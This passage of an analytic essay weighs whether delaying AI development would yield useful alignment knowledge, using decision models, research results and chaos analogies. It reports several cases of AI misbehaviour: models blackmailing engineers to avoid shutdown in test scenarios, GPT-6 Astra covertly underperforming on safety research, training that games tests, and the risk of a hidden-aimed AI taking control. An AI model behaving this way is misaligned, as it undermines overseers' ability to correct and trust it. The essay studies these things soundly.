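If adoption is irreversible, bad news can save the regulator only from adopting the rest. The value is then

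*x*(*b* − *md*) + *D*[(*b* − *md*) + *mx*(1 − *x*)(*d* − *b*)],

or 0.18 + 0.2*x* + 0.54*x*(1 − *x*). A larger first step teaches more but leaves less to decide afterwards. The best compromise is

*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *md*)/[2*Dm*(*d* − *b*)] ≈ 0.685,

so the regulator should adopt a little over 68 percent at first. This is worth about 0.43. Irreversibility also leaves much less room for adopting AI as an experiment, since a regulator should now adopt none of it once *m* is above about 0.29.

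Finally, suppose that adoption teaches nothing but that time alone reveals any harm with probability *w*. If adoption is irreversible, the value is

*x*(*b* − *md*) + *D*[(*b* − *md*) + *mw*(1 − *x*)(*d* − *b*)].

When *w* is 0.8, the value is 0.612 − 0.232*x*, so any early adoption lowers it and the regulator should adopt nothing in the first period. Waiting is worth about 0.61, while full adoption is still worth 0.38. Waiting is better whenever *w* is above about 0.37.

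| How the regulator learns | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Adopt fully (0.38) | Adopt fully (0.38) |
| Only from adoption | Adopt fully (0.92) | Adopt about 68 percent (0.43) |
| From time alone, with probability 0.8 | Adopt fully (0.81) | Adopt nothing yet (0.61) |

So the same benefits, damage and probabilities can justify anything from full adoption to none. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is may still disagree about whether to delay it, because they expect the evidence to come from different sources.

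Two of the solutions printed in the January 2024 draft of Gans's paper do not follow from its objective functions, so anyone using the model with other numbers should start from those functions. The draft's formula for the reversible threshold has a mistaken minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the threshold from 0.39 to 0.61. With that higher threshold, the regulator would adopt fully at *m* = 0.5 and expect to lose 0.55. For irreversible adoption, the draft's formula gives an initial level of 0.94 instead of 0.685. These errors do not affect the paper's main argument, which Gans (2025) repeats in the abstract of the version published in *Economic Policy*.

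Gans thinks that lab learning works well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in tests and in use, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once millions of them use it. In education, AI may weaken students' motivation but also give them new ways to learn, and a laboratory is unlikely to show the net effect. Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that unless people are already very worried, a pause makes sense only if they can use it to find out about such harms.

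His model is much less suitable for catastrophes. If the harm were a hundred times worse and a hundred times less likely, the best initial level of irreversible adoption would fall only from about 68 to about 64 percent. This is because the model assumes that partial adoption does only partial damage, and that the regulator will still be there in the second period to use what it learned in the first. Neither assumption holds for a system that could permanently take control.

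### A speed limit for both kinds of learning

In practice, people learn about AI in both ways, and the worked case can include both. Suppose that any harm may show up through adoption, with probability *x*, or independently through time, with probability 0.5. The best initial level of irreversible adoption is then about 37 percent. If the probability that time reveals harm is above about 0.69, the regulator should wait before allowing any adoption.

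In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a much more general version of this problem. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. The company learns which from both the scale it has reached and the time that has passed, and the two kinds of learning can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only after the technology has reached a large scale and some time has passed.

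A regulator, who may know less than the company, can tax it or limit what it does. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result.

They propose an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The company pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap and may not exceed it, and the regulator moves the cap as new information arrives. In the worked case with both kinds of learning, the regulator would set the cap at 37 percent in the first period. In the second, it would lift the cap if no harm had appeared and otherwise leave it unchanged.

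Koh and Sanguanmoo first prove that no other policy offers a better guarantee. If the company knows only what the regulator knows, no policy does better than having the regulator choose the path itself, so no policy can guarantee more. A company that knows more can depart from this path only by going slower. They assume that the company is bolder than society because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains, so if the company chooses to go slower, society benefits too.

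Other policies can match the adaptive speed limit's guarantee. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem, which assumes a finite number of technology levels, shows that the speed limit is the only one of these policies that the regulator would never do better by changing. Companies can therefore trust the regulator to keep to it without a binding promise.

These are strong results, but they depend on the company losing whenever society loses, even if it loses less. The model doesn't cover a company that profits from the harm, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example of social media platforms making money from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. The model also assumes that there is only one company and that the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it.

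They do think that the 2023 letter calling for a pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from continued scaling. This is a fair point about learning by doing, and close to Amodei's reason for opposing a slowdown at the time. But a good result doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. It is also little evidence that the next step will be safe, since a technology that was safe to learn from at one level of capability may not be at a higher one.

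### Information that someone can use

A delay that produces a lot of information is still useless if the information can't change the choice, as with the 60 percent signal in the running example. This can happen to people who oppose the step as well as those who favour it. In Gans's model, a regulator who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of harm will not adopt AI without more evidence. A test that finds no harm should change the regulator's mind only if the test catches real harm at least two-thirds of the time. If the test is weaker than that, the regulator should refuse whatever the result.

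Before agreeing to a delay, the people responsible should name one result that would lead them to go ahead and another that would lead them to stop. If they can't name both, they have probably already decided, and the research will only delay acting on that decision.

The people who learn more must also be able and willing to act on it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the argument that we should keep humanity going even if we are unsure its future will be good, because later generations will know more and can still choose to end it. The essay argues that people living in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the motivation to do that, since a world whose people had both would be unlikely to have become so terrible. It quotes the researchers Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argue that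 most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, and that those agents would make worse decisions than we would.

Better information is not much help if people ignore it when the step is bad, even if they usually make the right choice. In the running example, suppose that waiting brings perfect information, but that commercial pressure or wishful thinking will lead people to take the step even if it is bad. They will make the right choice 70 percent of the time, but because they will take the step in every case, waiting is worth 22.5, the same as if they learn nothing. By contrast, with the 80 percent signal and an equal chance of heeding it in good and bad cases, waiting is better than acting now if that chance is above about one in eight.

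One commenter on the essay objected that its title was too broad, since the argument is only about preventing extinction. Another thought that option value works best when the person who keeps the option open is also the one who will use it. Both comments help in applying the essay to AI. During a pause of a year or two, much the same people remain in charge, and nobody has yet built the system that might take control away from them. The essay's argument is therefore stronger against releasing a dangerous system and correcting problems later than against a pause, because if the release goes badly enough, the people who were supposed to correct it may no longer be able to.

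Delay has a similar problem when the people waiting have no means of acting. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that if governments start building their capacity to respond only once AI's risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Legislators who follow Rinehart's advice to keep their authority in reserve face this difficulty. If they want to wait two years before regulating, they should spend that time hiring people who can test AI systems and giving someone the legal power to stop a release if the tests go badly.

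## Whether a delay would produce knowledge about AI alignment

Even a government with skilled testers and the power to stop a release needs to know how to tell whether a system is safe, and nobody yet knows that with much confidence. The case for delaying advanced AI therefore depends heavily on whether researchers would use the time to find out.

People who debate whether a delay would produce knowledge about AI alignment often conflate three questions: whether that knowledge grows with time, whether researchers need stronger models to get it, and whether what they learn from one model still holds for a more capable one. For example, a researcher could learn a lot about today's models in a year and still know little about the models released the year after.

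### How much the research has to achieve

In the running example so far, waiting has helped the chooser only by letting them decline a bad step. Alignment research could also make a bad step less likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the danger from AI depends on how people build it, and that the right choices can make it very small. He objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

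Write *p* for the probability of a bad step today and *c* for the fraction of that danger that research during the delay removes. Acting now is worth 100 − 250*p*. If the chooser waits one period and then takes the step, it is worth 0.9 × [100 − 250*p*(1 − *c*)]. Waiting is better when

*c* > (0.4 − *p*)/(9*p*).

| Probability of a bad step today (*p*) | Share of the danger that research must remove |
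|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 percent |
| 0.2 | 11 percent |
| 0.1 | 33 percent |
| 0.05 | 78 percent |
| Below 0.04 | Even removing all of it is not enough |

So two people can agree about how productive safety research is and still disagree about a delay, because the one who is less worried to begin with needs the research to achieve much more. (A loss larger than 150 would lower every figure in the table, and most people who fear an AI catastrophe have a much larger loss in mind.)

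Research done during a delay also has to apply to later systems. If it halves the danger in today's models and *p* is 0.1, the delay is worthwhile only if at least two-thirds of that improvement carries over to the next system.

If the improvement doesn't carry over to the new system but people believe it does, the research can do harm. Suppose that *p* is 0.5, so the step has an expected value of −25 and the chooser refuses it. A year of research then makes today's models behave much better, and the chooser concludes that *p* has fallen to 0.25, which would make the step worth 37.5. If the research doesn't work on the new system, the step is still worth −25, but the chooser now takes it. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the chooser has misread the evidence.

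### The case for a year or two

Amodei changed his mind about slowing down because of how models have developed since 2023. In September he wrote that studying the alignment risks of the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that if slowing down gave developers even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

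The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder wants time for better-run operations, alignment, more thorough testing, and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model.

The claim that a delay would produce knowledge about alignment assumes that researchers now have enough to study but too little time to study it. GPT-6 Astra is a good example. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI staff first noticed on August 20 that the model was quietly doing poor work on safety research. The company unveiled the model two weeks later. When it published its investigation on November 4, it still hadn't established the cause. A delay of a few months would have let OpenAI publish the investigation before customers began using the model.

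Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks a year or two is far too little. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI helping them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doesn't specify a length of time. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants developers to stop improving their most advanced algorithms until alignment and security are good enough to continue.

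Nobody can reliably measure how much alignment research remains, so "a year or two" and "many years" are both informed guesses. It is easier to check whether a policy would produce the delay its supporters want. In November Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. By Amodei's argument, researchers need at least six times that two-month delay, so the waiting period would have to be much longer or come with other measures.

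### What a pause in 2023 would have taught

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause in AI development in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She said alignment depended on a feedback loop in which researchers notice that a model misbehaves, choose a correction, and see whether it works. They need this loop because almost nobody gets a complex system right the first time. She thought a pause would confine researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which developers could already align "pretty well", leaving little to correct.

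Belrose treated the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment, because alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments on simple systems. In her view this did very little good and may have done harm, because plausible mistakes became orthodoxy without evidence to refute them. She expected a pause to bring another such period.

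Nobody paused, so we can compare her argument with what researchers found in the stronger models that followed, and part of it holds up well. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of ordinary chat. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for models that acted on their own with software tools. In tests with fictional scenarios, some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. A team restricted to GPT-4 would have had trouble discovering this, since GPT-4 could barely act as an agent.

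But the same episode weakens the case for Belrose's confidence that alignment was going well. Developers had aligned GPT-4 fairly well for chat, but the method failed once models began to do a different kind of work. So she was probably too reassured by success with weaker models, though she was probably right that researchers needed stronger ones.

Her argument is a much weaker objection to a pause that starts now. Researchers would still have models that deceive people, break out of tests and hide some of their reasoning, so they would get plenty of feedback as they tried to correct these faults. The argument could become strong again later in a long pause, if researchers fixed every problem they could find in the existing models and had to guess about the remaining ones.

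Belrose also worried that if chips keep improving during a pause, developers could train a much more powerful system as soon as it lifts, and that this system might differ greatly from anything researchers had studied. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy sixteen times as much after ten years, but only about 1.7 times as much after a two-year delay. The problem is therefore serious for a long pause that ends suddenly, but fairly small for the delay that Amodei describes.

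### Better methods on an old model

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that better alignment methods can do a lot for an old model. This suggests that alignment research can advance without stronger models.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, in fictional dilemmas that gave it a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. It could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average it misbehaved 22 percent of the time. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples and repeated the tests. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

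| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 percent |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15 percent |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million | About 3 percent |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1 percent |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1 percent |

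The advice examples are the most interesting because they look so unlike the tests. In them, a person has a dilemma and the AI only discusses it, with no tools to use and nothing of its own at stake. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, and it also gave the best results on a separate automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

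Training on close copies of the tests lowered the measured rate of blackmail and sabotage but made no difference on the separate assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common. This is a real case of the false confidence in the running example.

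None of the improvement from 22 percent to 1 percent came from a stronger model. Researchers were training Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4 also wrote the advice examples. Anthropic was building better models at the time and may have got ideas from them, but in principle researchers could have done all of this work during a pause.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. *Model Spec Midtraining*, a companion study by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different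 values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. Researchers can therefore use the models they already have to study how far training generalises and how to change it.

All these results are about carrying a lesson from one situation to another, and they provide much less evidence about carrying it from one level of capability to another. Anthropic has used the methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

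The better methods also took time to find. Kutasov and colleagues began with the obvious method, which generalised poorly, and found a better one only after trying many versions of the training data. A developer with a deadline might well have stopped at the first method, because its scores were improving.

### Understanding why a method works

A good test score shows that a method worked on one model. Knowing why it worked would help predict whether it will work on the next, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. Interpretability research might eventually provide the explanation, but its recent history is a reason not to assume that safety will improve in proportion to the time spent on research.

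Researchers had failed to match concepts to single neurons, the simple units that make up an AI model, but in 2023 they found that they could match them to combinations of neurons. Tens of millions of dollars in funding followed. Much of the excitement had gone by 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Techniques that worked on tiny models failed on real ones, and different teams produced different maps of which combinations matched which concepts in the same model. A combination that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection. Lie detectors built from these maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

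Researchers learned something in those two years. Much of it was that their approach didn't work, which is useful to know but doesn't make any model safer.

According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers then gave up hope of finding a single technique that would explain everything. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team turned to tasks it could test on today's models.

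The outlook may be improving. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that roughly 90 percent of the neuron signals in a preliminary audit of one language model had one main function. If this holds up, models are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but doesn't think it shows that interpretability is nearly solved, let alone alignment.

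The guaranteed length of a delay could also change what researchers study. A team that expects dangerous systems soon has good reason to give up on a deep theory and build a monitor that works now, but a team guaranteed five years could attempt both. Five one-year extensions would probably produce much less theory than a single five-year commitment, because each year the team would be planning for the pause to end.

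### The first system that could take control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that any number of lessons from weaker systems will be enough. They make the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky had earlier said that people have to succeed on the "first sufficiently-critical try", a phrase Belrose quotes.

If development continues, there will at some point be a first AI system that could take control from people and keep it. Developers can survive mistakes with earlier systems and learn from them, but after a mistake with this one they may not get another attempt. They therefore need to know whether it is safe when all of their testing has been on systems that could not have taken control.

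That difference matters because a system may behave well for more than one reason. An AI with good aims will leave its developers in charge, but an AI with bad aims will also do so for as long as it expects that trying to take control would fail. The two will behave the same way until the situation changes. Watching them for longer doesn't help to tell them apart, and a small-scale trial can't do so either if the system can tell that it is only a trial.

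Soares compares the problem to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. Space probes often work even though the whole mission can't be rehearsed, partly because engineers know the physics, which is the same in space as on the ground. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's aims change as it becomes more capable. If the argument is right, a delay is most valuable when researchers use it to develop such a theory, and much less so when they use it to improve test scores.

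Belrose answers that we have only one chance if progress is sudden. But if each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, developers can use AIs they have already tested to help align the next one, and can intervene when something goes wrong. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also said that the only way he knows to solve the problem is through repeated attempts.

Smaller steps help because lessons from one system are more likely to apply to the next. But there will still be a first system that could succeed, and its developers may not recognise it. The steps may also not stay small. Amodei wants to slow down mainly because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, which makes sudden progress more likely than it seemed in 2023.

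If we could learn nothing about stronger systems by studying weaker ones, there would be no point in a delay to study the weaker ones. We would have to conclude that stronger systems should never be built, or at least not until there is a completely different way to make them. Most alignment researchers don't go that far. They think findings from one generation of models apply to the next to some degree, so the findings are worth having.

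### What recent models suggest about transfer

Anthropic itself relies on transfer when it judges its new models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The report also says this could be wrong, because a model's capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

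METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

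The risk may be low today largely because the models are weak. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic. If that is what keeps people safe, the models' good record is little evidence that stronger ones will be safe. Limited capability is a protection that is sure to disappear as models improve, and it may not last long. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

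OpenAI's models provide a more direct example of a finding about one model that didn't hold for its successor. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) compared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. One version of each pair looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the other, without saying that it was holding back. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, showed essentially no gap. Anyone who had tested Sol thoroughly and assumed that its successor would behave much the same would have missed the problem.

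The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during Astra's reinforcement learning. This is some evidence against another of Belrose's arguments, that training methods would detect a model's hidden intentions and almost surely remove them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically trying to sabotage safety research, and the simplest explanation is that it was too cautious about work that looked dangerous. Still, training had strengthened a kind of concealment that nobody wanted. Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, took this as a sign that developers don't know what is happening inside their models and should back off.

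Stronger models can also be harder to study. When OpenAI launched Astra, it said the model was more likely than earlier ones to disguise its reasoning. "Progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment," its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in Bensinger's *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026). If researchers wait for the next model before doing the research, they may see failures that today's models don't show, but they may also find it harder to interpret what they see.

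### Whether AI can do the research

A year's delay could produce much more than a year of human work if AI systems do a large part of the research. They have already begun doing some of it. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude, working on its own, trained other models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception and flattery.

Anthropic describes measuring success in alignment research as enormously challenging, and Kutasov and colleagues' experiments show why. A researcher who only wants a better score can get it by training the model on examples close to the test, which makes the model look safer without making it much safer in other situations. An automated researcher could do this thousands of times before a person noticed.

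Astra adds the problem of an AI model that doesn't always try when doing research. It completed nearly 40 percent less of the graded work. That would be a problem even if people knew about it, but if they don't, they may decide that a good idea has failed and drop it. One OpenAI researcher's project made no progress for days until they switched to another model. A cheap precaution would be to give important tasks to several different models and investigate when the results disagree, though this won't help if the models share the same fault.

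AI labour is a good reason to expect more research from a delay, but its contribution should be discounted until people can check the results. Developing ways to check them would be a sensible first use of the time.

### Three measurements

Developers could replace some of this argument with evidence, and they could start without delaying anything.

Researchers could test whether knowledge grows with time by keeping one model fixed and applying their newest methods to a fresh copy every three months. Outsiders would then test each copy on situations the researchers hadn't seen. If the failure rate kept falling, knowledge would be growing with time alone. If it levelled off, a longer pause at that level of capability would be hard to justify. Kutasov and colleagues came close to this with Sonnet 4, though they chose most of the tests themselves.

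Researchers might need stronger models to study, or as assistants in their research. To test the first need, they could check whether the important failures found in 2026 also occur in models from 2024 and 2025. Any that do could have been studied without waiting for the newer models. To test the second, two teams could study the same old model, one using the latest AI assistants and the other using older ones.

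Testing whether lessons from earlier models apply to later ones requires predictions made in advance. Before testing a new model, a developer would publish how often it expects each kind of failure, based only on what it learned from earlier models, and would then run the tests without first adjusting its method. Several generations of such predictions would show whether the errors were shrinking or growing. This record could never include the final step, to a system that might succeed in taking control. But a developer that was badly wrong about each of its last three models would have no good reason to trust its prediction about such a system.

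## Whether chaotic dynamics favour waiting

If a developer predicts its next model's faults badly because it hasn't yet studied the right things, more study will help. But more study will help very little if the faults depend on details too small for anyone to measure. This is typical of *chaotic* systems such as the weather, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so two copies of the system that start out almost the same soon behave quite differently.

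Chaos can be a reason to put off a decision until the event it concerns is close enough to forecast, but it can also be a reason to act early or often.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast

Suppose that a barge has broken loose in a turbulent sea and may hit an oil platform. The platform's crew know the barge's position to within one metre. Errors in their forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once it could be wrong by more than a kilometre, a thousand times the error they started with. (These figures are invented.)

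If the error today is δ₀, the error after *t* days is roughly

δ(*t*) = δ₀e^(λ*t*).

Here λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the rate at which small errors grow. It is unrelated to the λ in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. A positive exponent indicates chaos in a system that stays within bounds, as the weather does. For the barge, λ is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day.

The *predictability horizon* is how far ahead a forecast remains useful. If Δ is the largest error the crew can tolerate, the horizon is

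*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀) = ln(1000)/0.35 ≈ 20 days.

Better instruments don't let the crew forecast much further ahead. Measuring the barge's position ten times as precisely would gain them less than seven days. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe this as logarithmic returns. Waiting is much more effective. If the possible collision is 25 days away, the crew can't forecast it today, but in five days it will be 20 days away and they will just be able to. To gain those five days from better instruments, they would have to measure almost six times as precisely.

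The prediction horizons of real systems can be very short. According to Heninger and Johnson, weather simulations do worse than historical averages for the same place after about ten days. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk in the machine, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces.

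### Pushing early, late or often

The crew have a tug that can push the barge. If they push it 25 days before the possible collision, they are as likely to cause the collision as to prevent it, because they don't know where the barge is heading. The case for waiting is that they can aim a later push.

But the growth that spoils the forecast also increases the effect of a small push. A push that moves the barge one metre today will have moved it about a kilometre after 20 days.

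| Days before the possible collision | Forecast error | Effect of a one-metre push by then |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.8 km | 5.8 km |
| 20 | 1 km | 1 km |
| 15 | 180 m | 180 m |
| 10 | 32 m | 32 m |
| 5 | 6 m | 6 m |

The two columns are the same because the same process produces both. Each day of waiting improves the crew's aim and reduces the effect of a given push by the same factor. So if they can push only once, they should do it soon after the collision comes within the predictability horizon. Waiting longer gives them precision they don't need and requires a harder push.

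If they can push more than once, it's better still to correct the barge's course regularly. By measuring its position every two days and pushing it back each time, they could indefinitely keep it within about two metres of where they want it. To keep it within a kilometre for 100 days with a single push, they would need to place it to within about a hundredth of the width of an atom. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, though they would have to make adjustments every day.

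Regular correction is also the best answer to some claims about what chaos rules out. Heninger and Johnson argue that even a superintelligent AI couldn't predict some human behaviour, which might make people harder for it to manipulate. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that a machine being unpredictable without a player doesn't show that a player's skill is limited. Another, in the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, pointed out that expert players keep the ball where they can still control it. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would stop a superintelligent AI from outsmarting humanity.

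The replies seem right about control, since anyone who can keep watching and correcting needs only short forecasts. This applies to an AI system trying to manage people, and also to people trying to manage an AI system while they can still correct it.

### When the forecast comes too late

Now suppose the crew don't have a tug and need 30 days to bring one in. The forecast becomes useful only 20 days ahead, so if they wait for it and it shows that the barge will hit the platform, the tug will arrive too late. They have to either decide earlier, using only the general odds that a drifting barge hits a platform, or find a faster way to get a tug.

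Those general odds may not improve with waiting either. A town that has kept flood records for two hundred years knows roughly how often the river floods, but not in which year it will flood next. Another year of records would hardly change that estimate. The forecast will be excellent a few days before a flood, but that is too late to build a flood wall. The town should decide now whether to build one. If its records went back only five years, waiting might help, but because the town doesn't yet know how often the river floods, not because of chaos.

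Heninger and Johnson describe some chaotic systems in which even the averages change unpredictably, and others that can settle into one of several patterns depending on how they start. If a system is about to settle, an early push may be the only way to influence which pattern it settles into with little effort, and people who wait for a better forecast may lose that chance.

### Evacuating before a hurricane

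Hurricane forecasts improve as a storm approaches, but preparing takes time. The usual rule is to prepare when preparing costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of a strike. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, pointed out that this rule ignores the value of the next forecast.

In their model, forecasters update the storm's position every six hours. Write *V*(*j*) for the lowest expected cost when the storm is at position *j* and nobody has prepared yet, *C*(*j*) for the cost of preparing at that point, and *q*(*j*, *k*) for the probability that the storm moves next to position *k*. Then

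*V*(*j*) = min{*C*(*j*), Σₖ *q*(*j*, *k*)*V*(*k*)}.

The official prepares only if that costs no more than waiting six hours and then making the best choice.

Suppose a storm would cost an unprepared city 1 if it struck, preparing now costs 0.1, and the probability of a strike is 0.2. By the usual rule, the city should prepare now, since 0.1 is less than 0.2. But suppose that in six hours the storm will either have turned out to sea or have a 0.4 probability of striking, with equal chances of each, and that preparing in a hurry will then cost 0.15. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, so the city should wait. If the next forecast were going to leave the probability at 0.2, waiting would only raise the cost of preparing to 0.15.

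Lederer's *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability* (2008) summarises how Regnier and Harr's model performed. They based it on 538 Atlantic storms from 1950 to 2002 and set the cost of timely preparation at a tenth of the loss it would prevent. Planning for better forecasts lowered expected costs by up to 6 percent in Norfolk, Virginia, and up to 8 percent in Galveston, Texas. The savings were largest when preparation took 24 to 60 hours. In 10,000 simulated storms, false alarms fell by about a quarter, but strikes on unprepared places became slightly more common.

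Eight percent is only part of the value of waiting, because officials who follow the usual rule also look at each new forecast before deciding. The comparison measures the further benefit of planning for the forecasts to improve.

Whether to wait can depend as much on how soon the forecast will improve as on how great the danger is. In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr compare two officials who each face a severe hurricane that is 36 hours away and has a 30 percent chance of bringing hurricane-force winds. In Miami, the forecast is unlikely to improve much for at least 12 hours, so the official might reasonably order an evacuation immediately. In Norfolk, the forecast is likely to improve dramatically within 6 to 12 hours, so the official might wait 12 hours and order a faster evacuation if necessary.

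Regnier and Harr therefore recommend an *information forecast*, which estimates how much the main forecast will have improved by each later time. People considering a delay in AI development rarely have anything like this. Supporters of a pause would have a stronger case if they could say what they expect to know after six months that they don't know now.

Even officials who use the forecasts well must trade missed hurricanes against false alarms. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) found that officials who accept no more than a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a strike must expect at least 76 percent of their evacuations to be false alarms, and more than 90 percent in some places. If rarely missing a hurricane requires a high false alarm rate, a single false alarm is not evidence that the official was wrong to act.

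The alternative is to prepare faster, so that officials can wait for a better forecast and still act in time. Regnier estimated that cutting the lead time for decisions from 72 to 48 hours in major population centres could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average. *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, which uses official forecasts from 2014 to 2018, found that where officials decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour cut in lead time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10 percent in some regions.

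### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In late December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid about 60 metres wide and named it 2024 YR4. An asteroid that size could devastate a city, and they soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) and *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (BBC Sky at Night Magazine, 2025) record how NASA's estimate of the chance of impact changed.

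| Date | Estimated probability of hitting Earth |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05 percent |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55 percent |
| 28 January | 1.2 percent |
| 18 February | 3.1 percent |
| 19 February | 1.5 percent |
| 20 February | 0.28 percent |
| 23 February | 0.005 percent |

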